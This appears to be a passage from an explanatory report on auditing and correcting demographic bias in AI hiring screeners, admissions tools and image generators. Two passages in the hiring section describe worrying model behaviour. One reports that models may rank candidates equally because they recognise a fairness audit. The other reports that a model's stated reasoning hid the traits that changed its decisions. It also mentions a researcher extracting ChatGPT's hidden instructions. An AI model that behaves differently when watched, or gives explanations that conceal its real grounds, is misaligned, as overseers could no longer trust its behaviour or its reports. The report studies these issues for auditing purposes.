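Meta's description contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have led the models to favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, but the gap stayed about the same, and they did not find out what caused it. Even in this more realistic test, the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, which most recruiters would supply.

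The wording of an advertisement may also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models by having them play job seekers and rate their interest in a job from 1 to 10. When the advertisement used language that subtly signals exclusion, ratings were lowest for the Black characters, at 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. Within each racial group, ratings for women and men differed by at most 0.16 points. Ratings from imagined applicants don't show whom a recruiter would choose, but they are a reason to test more than one version of an advertisement.

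#### Current models

The most recent test found no clear bias in any of five current models. Vohra and Ravikiran sent about 40,000 requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The requests covered hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and the models rated applications, gave yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

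The gap in hiring results between Black and white applicants was close to zero. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and Black applicants were 0.2 percentage points less likely than white applicants to be shortlisted, with a margin of error that included zero. Applicants with Black names scored about 0.05 points higher on the five-point rating, which could be a small real advantage but did not pass the stricter test.

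The study also tested whether models behave well because they recognise an audit. When four candidates had identical résumés but different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness in 89% of cases. They might have been hiding a preference, but they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are weak evidence about how they treat race.

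To get a useful ranking, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the candidates different qualifications and rotated the names so that each racial group had strong and weak résumés equally often. The models' responses then identified the request as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. In hiring, these disguised rankings ruled out an average penalty for Black names larger than about a twentieth of a place.

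These results are consistent with those of Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and only 12 basic résumés for hiring, and short prompts also produced little bias in the earlier models. Someone would have to repeat the new test with company descriptions and strict hiring limits to find out whether newer models are fairer or the test was too simple. An employer should test the system with the same prompts, documents and cut-off that it uses for real applicants.

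### Whether the default person becomes the standard

In Wilson and Caliskan's audit, the groups that the models preferred did not match the groups that dominate each occupation. For example, female names had an advantage for some engineering jobs, although women hold only about 15% of them. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models instead treat white and male people as a general default, which is close to the idea that a model judges applicants against its default person.

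Their own results count against a simple version of this idea. A white default should still have helped white applicants when the names were equally common, and a male default should have helped white men against white women, but neither advantage appeared.

Other models also don't consistently favour the kinds of people they invent most often. When Amidei and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to invent people from personality questionnaires, about nine in ten were women, but GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues. GPT-4o invented more men than women but gave women higher scores in the test by An and colleagues. GPT-3.5 was more consistent on race, inventing mostly white people and favouring white names in one of the three tests.

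These comparisons combine studies that used different prompts and perhaps different model versions, so they can't settle the question. But they show that an auditor can't predict a model's hiring decisions from the people it describes.

### Whether human reviewers correct the system

Employers often have a person make the final decision, and An and colleagues recommend human oversight as a safeguard, but it may not work well. University of Washington researchers asked 528 people to choose between white, Black, Hispanic and Asian male job candidates. Participants showed little racial bias without advice, but when a simulated AI system made biased recommendations, their choices followed its bias.

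The experiment shows that an unbiased reviewer can become biased by following a system's advice. An employer could reduce this risk by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and then check how often reviewers change their minds and which candidates benefit. The participants made simulated choices, so recruiters who have to work with the person they hire might be more careful.

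Reading the system's explanations is unlikely to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasons that models gave for biased decisions and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either trait. A reviewer who sees a sensible explanation for one applicant can't tell that the same résumé would have got a different decision under another name.

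### What the law requires

Few laws require employers to audit these systems, as Wilson and Caliskan noted in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025). One of the best-known exceptions is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate selection rates by race and gender, and to publish the ratios between them.

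Gaebler and colleagues point out that the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them and doesn't require them to act on a bad result. In the first six months, employers published only 19 audits. The law also relies on selection rates, which can't show whether a disparity comes from a biased system or from differences in qualifications. An employer that wants to know the cause would also need to run a paired test.

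Applicants can also sue under ordinary discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs claim that Workday's screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the company must face these claims as a class action. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so it will have to undergo a formal assessment and continued monitoring. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

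## Auditing systems that write for or select the ideal student

Universities automated selection long before Amazon tried it. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that in the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first sift of applications. Assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants before interview, and the school made offers to roughly 70% of those it interviewed, so the first sift largely decided who got in. Franglen wanted to save time and to stop assessors from treating similar applicants differently.

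In 1979 the program and the assessors graded the same applicants, and their results matched 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection.

### A program that copied its selectors

In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, describes discovering by chance what the program was doing. In November 1986 he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was processing applications. The screen had fields for each applicant's sex and ethnicity. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as a white man and then as a non-Caucasian woman, changing nothing else. The score rose from 19 to 37. Lower scores were better, so the applicant would have got an interview only when entered as a white man.

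This paired test used only one pair, which is usually weak evidence. But a program with fixed rules gives the same answer every time, so one pair was enough to prove that sex and ethnicity affected the score. The 18-point difference also equals the sum of the penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports: 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which investigated breaches of Britain's race relations law. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted in the AI Incident Database, that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been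 denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of applicants, so 60 people would be roughly 12% of the interview places.

#### Whether anyone chose the weights

Accounts differ on where the penalties came from. According to IEEE Spectrum, Franglen told an internal review that the rules came from data on past admissions, which makes the program sound like a forerunner of machine learning. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) says that the programmer consciously added negative weights for women and non-Caucasians.

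The commission's report, which they quote, supports parts of both accounts. Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years and kept "adjusting the program accordingly", so a person set the weights to match past decisions. None of these accounts mentions an algorithm that calculated the weights automatically. Franglen, or anyone else who read the program, could therefore have seen the penalties.

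#### Why the school's own checks missed it

The high agreement between the program and the assessors is very weak evidence about fairness. Suppose bias keeps 60 of 2,000 applicants out of interviews and 60 others take their places. A biased panel and an unbiased but otherwise identical program would disagree about 120 applicants, or 6%, and agree about the other 94%. A fair program could therefore have matched the panel about as well as Franglen's did. The editorial describes the 90–95% as a correlation between gradings, which isn't quite the same as a share of matching decisions, but a correlation with biased gradings has the same weakness.

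A headcount of students would also have been reassuring, since about 12% of St George's students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains that 37% of non-Caucasian entrants to St George's came through clearing, which fills spare places after exam results come out, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Many of these non-Caucasian entrants had presumably failed to get an offer the first time and then earned a place with their grades. Comparing applicants' interview rates by race would have exposed the problem, but nobody had the figures because the national application form didn't ask about race, which the program guessed from surnames and places of birth.

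Evans raised the problem in 1984, and a manager told him to keep it confidential. The internal review also found that names and birthplaces affected the score. Franglen assured the committee that the effect was marginal, but in Collier's test it nearly doubled the score.

### From fixed rules to learned scores

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin later used GRADE ("graduate admissions evaluator"), a system whose weights did come from an algorithm. It estimated how likely the admissions committee was to accept each doctoral applicant. Its developers, Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, trained it on the committee's earlier decisions, using details such as grades, test scores, previous universities and the wording of recommendation letters. Reviewers could spend less time on applicants with very high or very low scores. The department dropped GRADE in 2020,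 saying it had become too difficult to maintain. Critics had also objected that it would perpetuate the committee's past preferences.

As at Amazon, a learned system can pick up indirect signals of group membership, such as a degree from an expensive university. An auditor won't find a 15-point penalty in its code, so they have to test its scores.

Some universities now use software to help score applicants' essays. At Virginia Tech, the software and one human reader each score every essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads the essay if the scores differ by more than two points. The University of North Carolina has used software to score applicants' writing since 2019. Neither university seems to have published an audit that breaks the scores down by sex, race or family income. In Europe, admissions software will fall under the same high-risk rules as recruitment software.

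Virginia Tech's two-point rule is a sensible way to catch a badly misread essay, but much less useful against a consistent bias. If the software marked every essay from one group a point too low, the rule would bring in a second reader only when the software's and first reader's marks were already far enough apart for that point to trigger it. If the software learned from readers who share the first reader's preferences, it and the first reader may give an essay similar marks that are both too low.

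### Models that favour poorer applicants

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, found that models asked to choose students mostly favoured those from poorer families. The history of St George's suggests the opposite, that a model will favour the kinds of people who have always got in.

The researchers created 30,000 fictional applicants, using published patterns from the Common App, an application form that many American colleges share. As in real life, richer applicants tended to have higher test scores and more activities, and more often went to private schools. The researchers then had four small open models (Qwen2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) act as a member of the admissions committee at each of 60 real colleges and answer only "admit" or "reject".

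The researchers estimated how much each detail changed an applicant's odds of admission, holding the other details constant. Odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection, so a 10% chance means odds of 0.11. The table shows how each detail would change the chance of admission for an applicant who starts at 10%. It leaves out Llama, which rejected almost everyone.

| Change in the profile | Odds multiplied by | A 10% chance becomes |
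|---|---|---|
| Applicant qualifies for a fee waiver | 1.86 to 5.87 | 17% to 39% |
| Academic record one-fifth of the field higher | 2.45 to 3.83 | 21% to 30% |
| Neighbourhood income one-fifth of the range higher | 1.03 to 1.08 | 10.3% to 10.7% |

Colleges waive the application fee for students from low-income families, so a waiver explicitly signals hardship. The models also strongly favoured applicants whose parents hadn't been to college, but slightly preferred those from private schools and richer neighbourhoods. Moving from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods to the richest multiplied the odds by about 1.13 to 1.36. An audit that changed only the postcode would therefore have found a small bias towards the rich, even though changing only the fee waiver would have revealed a large bias towards the poor.

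The models more plausibly learned this pattern from how people write about admissions than from who gets into selective colleges, because real admissions often disfavour first-generation and low-income applicants. Much of that writing treats success despite hardship as a sign of merit, which would make a poor background part of the *ideal* applicant's profile even where the *typical* entrant is well off. Later training to avoid discrimination could have the same effect. The audit didn't test either explanation.

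Favouring disadvantaged applicants can be unfair. When the prompt gave the college's acceptance rate, among applicants with the strongest records at the most selective colleges, Gemma admitted 27% of the poorest fifth, more than four times its rate for the richest fifth. American colleges that practise "holistic review" consider an applicant's circumstances, but Nghiem and colleagues point out that the colleges' guidelines don't call for marking down strong applicants who have had no hardship. An auditor can't judge whether the model's adjustment is too large until the college decides how large an adjustment it wants.

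#### When the models had to explain themselves

The researchers repeated a tenth of the decisions, this time asking for a short justification. They say in the abstract that this amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but in their statistical results the advantage of a fee waiver or first-generation status generally shrank.

The two statements rest on different evidence. The explanations often mentioned hardship: 67% cited first-generation status and 44% cited fee waivers. Models that changed decisions were especially likely to admit a poorer applicant they had first rejected, but they also reversed other decisions, and poorer applicants' overall advantage narrowed. For an audit of who gets in, the final decisions matter more than how often the explanations mention hardship.

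Asking for reasons also raised Llama's admission rates from near zero to fairly normal levels, so an audit's answer format should match the one in real use too.

The models were small by 2025 standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and larger ones may behave differently. The applications had no essays, so the audit can't show how a model would judge an applicant's writing.

### Whose writing a chatbot resembles

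Essays also matter because many applicants now use chatbots to help write them. If a chatbot writes like one kind of applicant, that style could become the standard for everyone.

In 2024, researchers compared more than 150,000 real admissions essays with over 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written to the same questions. The real essays came from Latino applicants to the University of California and from engineering applicants to a selective private university, all before ChatGPT's release. Software measured 76 features of each essay, such as how often it used verbs or words of more than six letters. For each feature, the researchers then calculated a distance:

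*D = the largest gap, at any value x, between the share of human essays at or below x and the share of AI essays at or below x*

D is 0 when the two sets of essays have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. On the features that best separated groups of applicants, the AI essays were closest to essays by men, people with college-educated parents, and people from neighbourhoods with many friendships across class lines.

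The result for men is fragile. When the researchers used all the features together to find the human essay most similar to each AI essay, the matching essays were more likely to be by women than applicants' essays in general. The result for privilege held up better. At the private university, about 95% of the matching essays came from applicants with a college-educated parent, compared with 82% of all applicants.

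The researchers also trained a formula to predict, from an essay's style, how many cross-class friendships people had in the writer's neighbourhood. On the University of California essays, real applicants averaged 0.84, while the formula gave the GPT-3.5 essays 1.33, higher than about nine in ten of the applicants' neighbourhoods. This probably overstates how closely the GPT-3.5 essays resemble those of privileged applicants. If richer applicants use slightly more long words and a chatbot uses far more than any applicant, the formula will assign the chatbot to a very privileged neighbourhood even though nobody there writes like that.

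#### Telling the model who the applicant is

In *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would change its style when given more information about the applicant. They had eight models write two essays for each of 29,232 real applicants to a selective engineering school. One prompt gave only the essay question and general instructions. The other also included the applicant's sex, race, home town and whether their parents had college degrees.

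They turned each essay into a list of numbers and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. All the scores are high, so how they compare matters more than their size.

| Essays compared | Average similarity, across demographic groups |
|---|---|
| Two human essays | 0.882 to 0.889 |
| A human essay and an AI essay | 0.852 to 0.863 |
| AI essays with and without the applicant's identity | 0.952 to 0.957 |

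Naming an identity barely changed the style of the AI essays. For most racial groups, it made them slightly less like the essays of real applicants from that group. Black applicants were the exception, but the AI essays for them still differed more from human writing than those for any other group. Another program could tell human essays from AI essays almost perfectly.

The subject matter did change. The AI essays tended to state outright the details the models had been given, as when GPT-4o opened an essay with "Growing up in Lexington, South Carolina, with my Asian heritage". The human essays used more everyday words such as "year", "friend" and "still", while the AI essays often used "challenge", "growth" and "resilience".

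#### Why the two comparisons can both be right

The 2024 comparison found a resemblance to privileged applicants, while Lee, Alvero and colleagues found much weaker resemblance to any group. Part of the difference comes from the measures, since counts of long words and verbs capture different features than a numerical summary of a whole essay. The applicants also differed between the two studies.

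But the results conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot's writing can be closest to one group's and still be far from every group's. Suppose that long words make up 16% of poorer applicants' essays, 18% of richer applicants' and 25% of a chatbot's (invented figures). The chatbot is closer to the richer applicants, but the 7-point gap between them is more than three times the 2-point gap between the two groups. The 2024 researchers likewise found a larger gap between people and AI than between groups of people.

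A chatbot's writing style and the story it tells can also suggest different kinds of people. Even when given no personal details, the models often used words such as "immigrant" and "first generation", and GPT-4o wrote as "the son of immigrants". The imagined applicant may therefore describe hardship in prose closer to that of well-off applicants. This fits the selection audit, in which models rewarded explicit labels of hardship but slightly preferred richer neighbourhoods and private schools. Judging a default by one trait can therefore mislead. For instance, the models that wrote about struggling students named Maria rarely gave that name to the star student.

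### AI help and real admission decisions

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, found no sign that poorer applicants gained from using chatbots in 81,663 applications to one selective American university between 2020 and 2024. Such a gain might be expected if chatbots write somewhat like privileged applicants. The researchers used fee waivers to identify poorer applicants and a detector to estimate how much of each essay resembled AI writing.

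In the 2024 admissions cycle, the average estimate was 10% for poorer applicants and 8% for the rest. Applicants with higher estimates were less likely to get in, even after the researchers accounted for grades, test scores and other details. At an estimate of 13%, the start of the researchers' "high use" category, the odds of admission were about 22% lower for poorer applicants and 11% lower for others, compared with similar applicants who showed no AI use.

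The penalty looks twice as large for poorer applicants, but that depends on measuring it in odds. In that cycle 12.3% of poorer applicants and 26.3% of others were successful, a figure that includes the waiting list. Applying the odds to those rates as a rough illustration gives:

| Applicants | Starting chance | Chance after the penalty | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fee waiver | 12.3% | 9.8% | 2.5 points |
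| Without a fee waiver | 26.3% | 24.0% | 2.3 points |

The two drops are almost the same in percentage points, but poorer applicants lose a larger share of their chance, about a fifth compared with about a tenth, because their chance was lower to begin with.

The study can't show that AI help caused the rejections. Applicants with weaker stories may have relied on chatbots more, and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions changed the process at about the same time. The detector also gave essays from before ChatGPT an average score of 3% to 5%, so some of what it counts as AI writing is human writing.

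People made these decisions, and it isn't known whether they recognised AI writing or found the essays dull. The researchers suggest that readers may be more suspicious of polished prose from a poorer applicant. That would explain why accounting for 11 measures of writing style shrank the difference between the groups by only 7%, but differences in the essays' content, which those measures don't record, could also explain it.

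An essay that resembles those of privileged writers on a few measures won't necessarily succeed as theirs do. A human reader may look for specific details that a chatbot leaves out, such as a friend or a particular year. Software trained to reward long words and smooth sentences might favour the essay without them, so a university that uses both human readers and software needs to check whether their judgements differ.

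### How to audit an essay scorer

An auditor should first ask what the score is meant to measure. If it measures writing quality, a parent's job shouldn't affect it. If it also includes credit for overcoming hardship, the university needs to say how much, or the auditor can't tell an intended adjustment from a bias.

The auditor also needs something better than past marks to compare the software with, because St George's showed how a program can match its selectors and share their prejudice. One option is a panel of trained readers who see only the essay and mark it independently. The auditor can then compare the software with the panel for each group:

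*extra gap = (software − panel, average for group A) − (software − panel, average for group B)*

Here is an invented example on a 12-point scale:

| Applicants | Software's average | Panel's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fee waiver | 7.6 | 8.0 | −0.4 |
| Without a fee waiver | 8.9 | 8.8 | +0.1 |

The software's marks differ by 1.3 points between the groups and the panel's differ by 0.8, so the software adds half a point to the gap. With 400 essays in each group, and a difference between software and panel marks that typically varies by about 1.5 points from essay to essay, the margin of error on that half point would be about 0.2. The panel's 0.8-point gap may reflect unequal schooling or the panel's own tastes, and this comparison can't separate the two.

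Paired tests can get closer to the cause. Essays usually have no name at the top, so the auditor has to change signals inside the text. For example, "My mother cleans offices" can become "my mother designs offices", with the rest of the essay unchanged. To test style separately, an editor can rewrite an essay with the small grammatical habits of someone who learned English later, or with longer words, while keeping the story the same. Changing the style may also change the quality, which could itself explain a difference in marks, so readers who don't know the purpose of the test should confirm that the versions are equally good.

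The auditor should also build pairs that test the effect of AI help, by having a chatbot polish essays written before ChatGPT and giving both versions to the software and to human readers. If polishing raises the software's mark but lowers the readers', using a chatbot could both help and hurt an applicant, which the auditor would miss by checking only one of the marks. The auditor should run this comparison separately for richer and poorer applicants, and show the fee waiver to only some readers, to see whether people judge polished writing more harshly when they know the writer is poor.

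Any rule for calling in a second reader also needs testing. The auditor should count how often the rule applies to each group and check whose marks rise as a result. In the example above, the half-point shift would rarely trigger a two-point rule, but it could change the result for an applicant near the cut-off. To find out how many people the shift affects, the university can rerun a past year's decisions without it and count the applicants whose result changes.

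These audits require demographic data, which the auditor should hold but the scorer should never see. For this reason, the commission that investigated St George's recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form. The university should then compare groups at every stage, from initial screening to final offer, because applicants who are disadvantaged at one stage may get in by another route and make the final numbers look fair.

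## Correcting a skewed default

A skewed default can be corrected by changing the training data, training the finished model further, steering the model as it generates an image, or editing the request before the model receives it. Changes to the data or the model affect every later request, but they require access that most people don't have. Anyone can edit a request, but this doesn't change the model's default, so the skew comes back whenever the edit doesn't apply.

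Most published tests of these methods aim for equal shares, whether or not that benchmark would suit a particular product.

### Changing the training data

A developer can give pictures of under-represented people more weight during training. If women are 20% of the mechanics in the training pictures, as in the earlier example, using each picture of a woman four times as often as each picture of a man gives both groups equal weight. But captions mention gender more often for women, so women would still be only 31% of the mechanics whose captions omit gender. To raise that share to half, the developer would have to use the pictures of women whose captions omit gender nearly nine times as often.

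Heavy repetition can make a model reproduce training pictures instead of creating new ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that this sometimes happened with DALL·E 2 because the dataset contained many copies of those pictures. Using each picture nine times may be harmless, but a much rarer group would need far more repetition.

OpenAI also found that filtering out explicit pictures could lead a model to draw more men and fewer women. For DALL·E 3, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones. OpenAI says in the system card that this reduced the bias against women, but gives no figure.

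The developer could also rewrite captions to mention gender equally often for male and female mechanics. Women's share of the ungendered captions would then rise from 10% to 20%, the same as their share of the pictures, and the developer would need to use each picture of a woman only four times as often to reach half. The same approach could work for race if captions identified white women as white as often as they identify Black women as Black.

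Recaptioning a whole dataset is practical. A technical paper on DALL·E 3 by OpenAI's Ramesh and others describes training a captioning model and using it to recaption the training pictures, which produced image models that follow prompts more reliably. The paper doesn't cover demographics, and the effect of naming majority traits on a model's default person seems to be untested. A captioning model that learned from human captions may also leave out "white", so the developer should count how often the new captions name each trait for each group.

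There is some evidence that training on different pictures can make a model's output fairer but lower its quality. In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a collection of faces they assembled for fairness research. Their fairness index, which is 1 when all groups have equal shares, rose from 0.52 to 0.62. But the pictures matched their prompts less well, and their score for visual appeal fell from 5.79 to 5.34.

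### Training the model towards a target

A developer can also train the model on its own output instead of changing the examples. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) does this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each training step, the model generates a batch of images of people, and a classifier estimates each person's gender or race. An algorithm then finds the smallest set of changes needed to bring the batch to the target. If nine of ten faces look male and the target is equal shares, it selects roughly four of the male-looking faces to change, favouring those with the least certain classifications. Training pushes those faces towards the new label, while a penalty keeps the rest of each picture close to the original.

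The researchers trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. They measured the average gap between groups' shares, which is 0 when all the shares are equal.

| Trait | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Race, in four groups | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Gender and race together | 0.21 | 0.06 |

For gender, this is like going from an 84–16 split to a 58–42 split. The correction was weaker on prompts less like the training prompts. On 40 prompts taken from real captions, such as one about a philosopher in an oil painting, the race gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

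Correcting one trait can shift others. When Shen and colleagues corrected race alone, the gender gap widened from 0.67 to 0.74. Correcting both gender and race reduced the share of depicted people aged about 40 or over from 20% to 15%. Adding a 25% target for that age group raised the share to 24.8% without undoing the other corrections.

The part of the model that a developer trains also matters. Training the network that removes noise sometimes damaged skin texture and produced some faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but people saw as the other. Shen and colleagues recommend training the part that interprets the prompt instead. Training just five tokens, placed in front of every prompt, cut the gender gap to 0.24.

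*LightFair* (2025) also trains only the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers. Across 80 occupations, gender skew tended to be stronger when the prompt's numbers were closer to those of pictures of one gender than to those of the other. The method therefore adjusts the encoder until the numbers for "a doctor" are equally far from those for male and female doctors. The image generator uses the corrected encoder only in the later steps of making a picture, to protect its quality. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method needed about a quarter of the usual training effort.

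#### Rewarding a balanced set of pictures

Two methods from 2026 use reinforcement learning, in which the model draws several pictures for one prompt and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Chen and colleagues reward each picture according to how rare its group is among the *N* pictures in the set. For gender, the reward is:

*reward = log((N − number in the group) / number in the group)*

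If eight pictures show men and two show women, each picture of a man scores −1.39 and each picture of a woman scores +1.39. When there are as many women as men, every picture scores zero. Training on six RTX 4090 graphics cards raised the fairness index for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.52 to 0.68, with little change in picture quality.

The index also covers prompts with a descriptive word, such as "a professional person" or "a successful person", so it is relevant to how models depict the ideal person. On nearly the worst of these prompts, the model's score rose from 0.37 to 0.56, although the training prompts contained no such words. Stable Diffusion XL scored best of eight models on neutral prompts, at 0.82, but only 0.29 on its hardest descriptive ones, a weakness that testing only "a person" would have missed.

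Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward the whole set for including every group. Their method, MultiMaxPO, takes the most convincing picture of each group and adds up those scores. A second convincing picture of a white person therefore adds almost nothing, while the first of a Black person adds a lot. If every picture clearly belongs to one group, the expected score is:

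*expected groups present = the sum, over all groups, of 1 − (1 − q)^k*

Here *q* is the group's share of the model's output and *k* is the number of pictures in the set. With two groups and two pictures, a 90–10 split scores 0.99 + 0.19, or 1.18, and an even split scores 1.5. Equal shares always give the highest score when the groups have equal weight.

This reward can still help when no picture in the set clearly belongs to a group, because the picture that comes closest gets some credit, but it can't teach a model to draw people it never draws.

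Onoda and colleagues also found that a correction may not carry over from one kind of prompt to another. On FLUX.1-dev, training with occupation prompts improved the gender balance in images of occupations, but training with prompts about unspecified people did not, because the two kinds of prompt produced images skewed towards opposite genders.

All these methods require the model's weights, so a company can use them on an open model it runs itself but not on a closed model it reaches through an API.

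### Steering the model while it draws

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's calculations for each picture. An early example is *Fair Diffusion*, which Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2023. When the program recognises an occupation in the prompt, it picks a gender at random and pushes the picture in that direction as it removes the noise. In simplified form:

*steered prediction = usual prediction + s × (prediction for the chosen gender − prediction without a prompt)*

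The number *s* sets the strength of the push. A developer can change the target without retraining by changing the odds of picking each gender. The weakness, as Shen and colleagues point out, is that the program has to recognise the occupation first, so it does nothing for jobs missing from its list.

Newer methods intervene at different points in generation. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) changes the numbers that represent the prompt. In a test on FLUX with 100 pictures per profession, it made the pictures more varied by gender, and one version also made them more varied by race. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) uses CLIP to guide how the model removes noise. *FAIRT2V* (2026) applies a training-free method to video generators, which take especially large amounts of compute to retrain.

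Steering can make pictures fit their prompts less well. Onoda and colleagues compared MultiMaxPO with two steering methods, FairImagen and Weak Guidance, and with a count-based reward like the one in *HoloFair*. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 200 occupations. Racial balance is 1 when five groups have equal shares, and a higher match score means the pictures fit the prompt better.

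| Method | Where it acts | Racial balance | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 0.49 | 0.222 |
| FairImagen | The numbers that represent the prompt | 0.52 | 0.152 |
| Weak Guidance | The drawing process | 0.74 | 0.156 |
| Reward based on counts | Training | 0.56 | 0.222 |
| MultiMaxPO | Training | 0.77 | 0.225 |

Weak Guidance balanced demographics almost as well as the best method, but its outputs matched the prompt much less closely. The researchers ran both steering methods at the settings that gave the most balance, so gentler settings might have kept the outputs closer to the prompt. They were also comparing their own method with competitors and relied entirely on automatic labels.

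The balance score combines all 200 occupations, so opposite skews in different jobs can cancel out. If every prompt produced the five racial groups in equal shares, 86% of sets of 16 pictures would include all five. The actual figure was 9% before MultiMaxPO training and 19% after. A user who asks for 16 pictures of one profession would notice much less improvement than the score's rise from 0.49 to 0.77 suggests.

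A correction can also make it harder to get images of the group that used to dominate. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) notes that a model corrected to draw more female doctors often has trouble drawing a male doctor when a user explicitly asks for one.

### Rewriting the request

In *prompt rewriting*, the product silently edits the user's request before sending it to the image model. This technique doesn't require access to the model's weights, so a company can add it to a model it rents.

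In July 2022, OpenAI made an early correction of this general kind to DALL·E 2, aiming for its images of people to reflect the world's population. OpenAI said only that the change worked "at the system level".

OpenAI documented its method for DALL·E 3 more fully. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe more varied people when it expanded a request. It also tested a second language model that rewrote the prompt again. The scores below combine several tests of whether the system behaved as OpenAI wanted, and are meaningful only relative to each other.

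| ChatGPT's instructions | Second rewriting step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 60.8 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Revised | None | 64.0 |
| Revised | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Revised | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. The revised instructions alone had raised the score by only about three points, while the best second step would have added another 13. The tests mainly measured how the system rewrote prompts, so they don't show how much the finished pictures changed.

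Early versions also rewrote too much, sometimes adding people to scenes or giving human features to things that weren't human. A word meant for one person could also affect another. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist next to the guitarist tended to look Asian too, but describing the guitarist as African did not have the same effect.

#### What users can see now

According to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), researcher Derek Leben obtained ChatGPT's hidden instructions in December 2023. The instructions called for giving different ancestries "EQUAL probability", but that rule was gone a month later. The rule may not have produced equal shares even while it was in force, because tuned language models are poor at sampling from a distribution even when they can describe it.

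OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that turns a basic prompt into a "well-researched and thought-through" picture, so the system still adds details that the user left out. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's Responses API also rewrites image prompts automatically, but returns the new text in the *revised_prompt* field. An auditor can count the demographic words in that field to see how much of a skew was already in the rewritten prompt.

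Prompt rewriting can also hinder users who know what they want. Popular AI cites a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target picture, and automatic rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58%. The study shows that a product should leave precise requests alone, though it wasn't about demographic edits.

### How often to add a word

Suppose that 7% of a system's doctors are women and the target is 39%, women's share of US doctors. A developer might expect to add "woman" to 32% of requests to make up the difference. That falls short, because some of the edited requests would have produced women anyway. If the developer adds the word to a fraction *f* of requests, and the rest still produce women at the base rate, then:

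*f + (1 − f) × base rate = target*

*f = (target − base rate) / (1 − base rate) = (0.39 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07) = 0.344*

Out of 1,000 requests, the 344 edited ones produce 344 images of women and the other 656 produce about 46, for a total of 390. This assumes the model always draws a woman when the prompt asks for one. If it did so only 95% of the time, the developer would divide by 0.95 − 0.07 instead and edit about 36% of requests.

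The calculation fails if the base rate changes with the prompt's wording, and Balestri's results for GPT Image 1.5 show how badly it can fail. The table applies the same 34.4% edit to the four prompts from that audit, keeping the 39% target for illustration.

| Prompt | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 35% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 40% |
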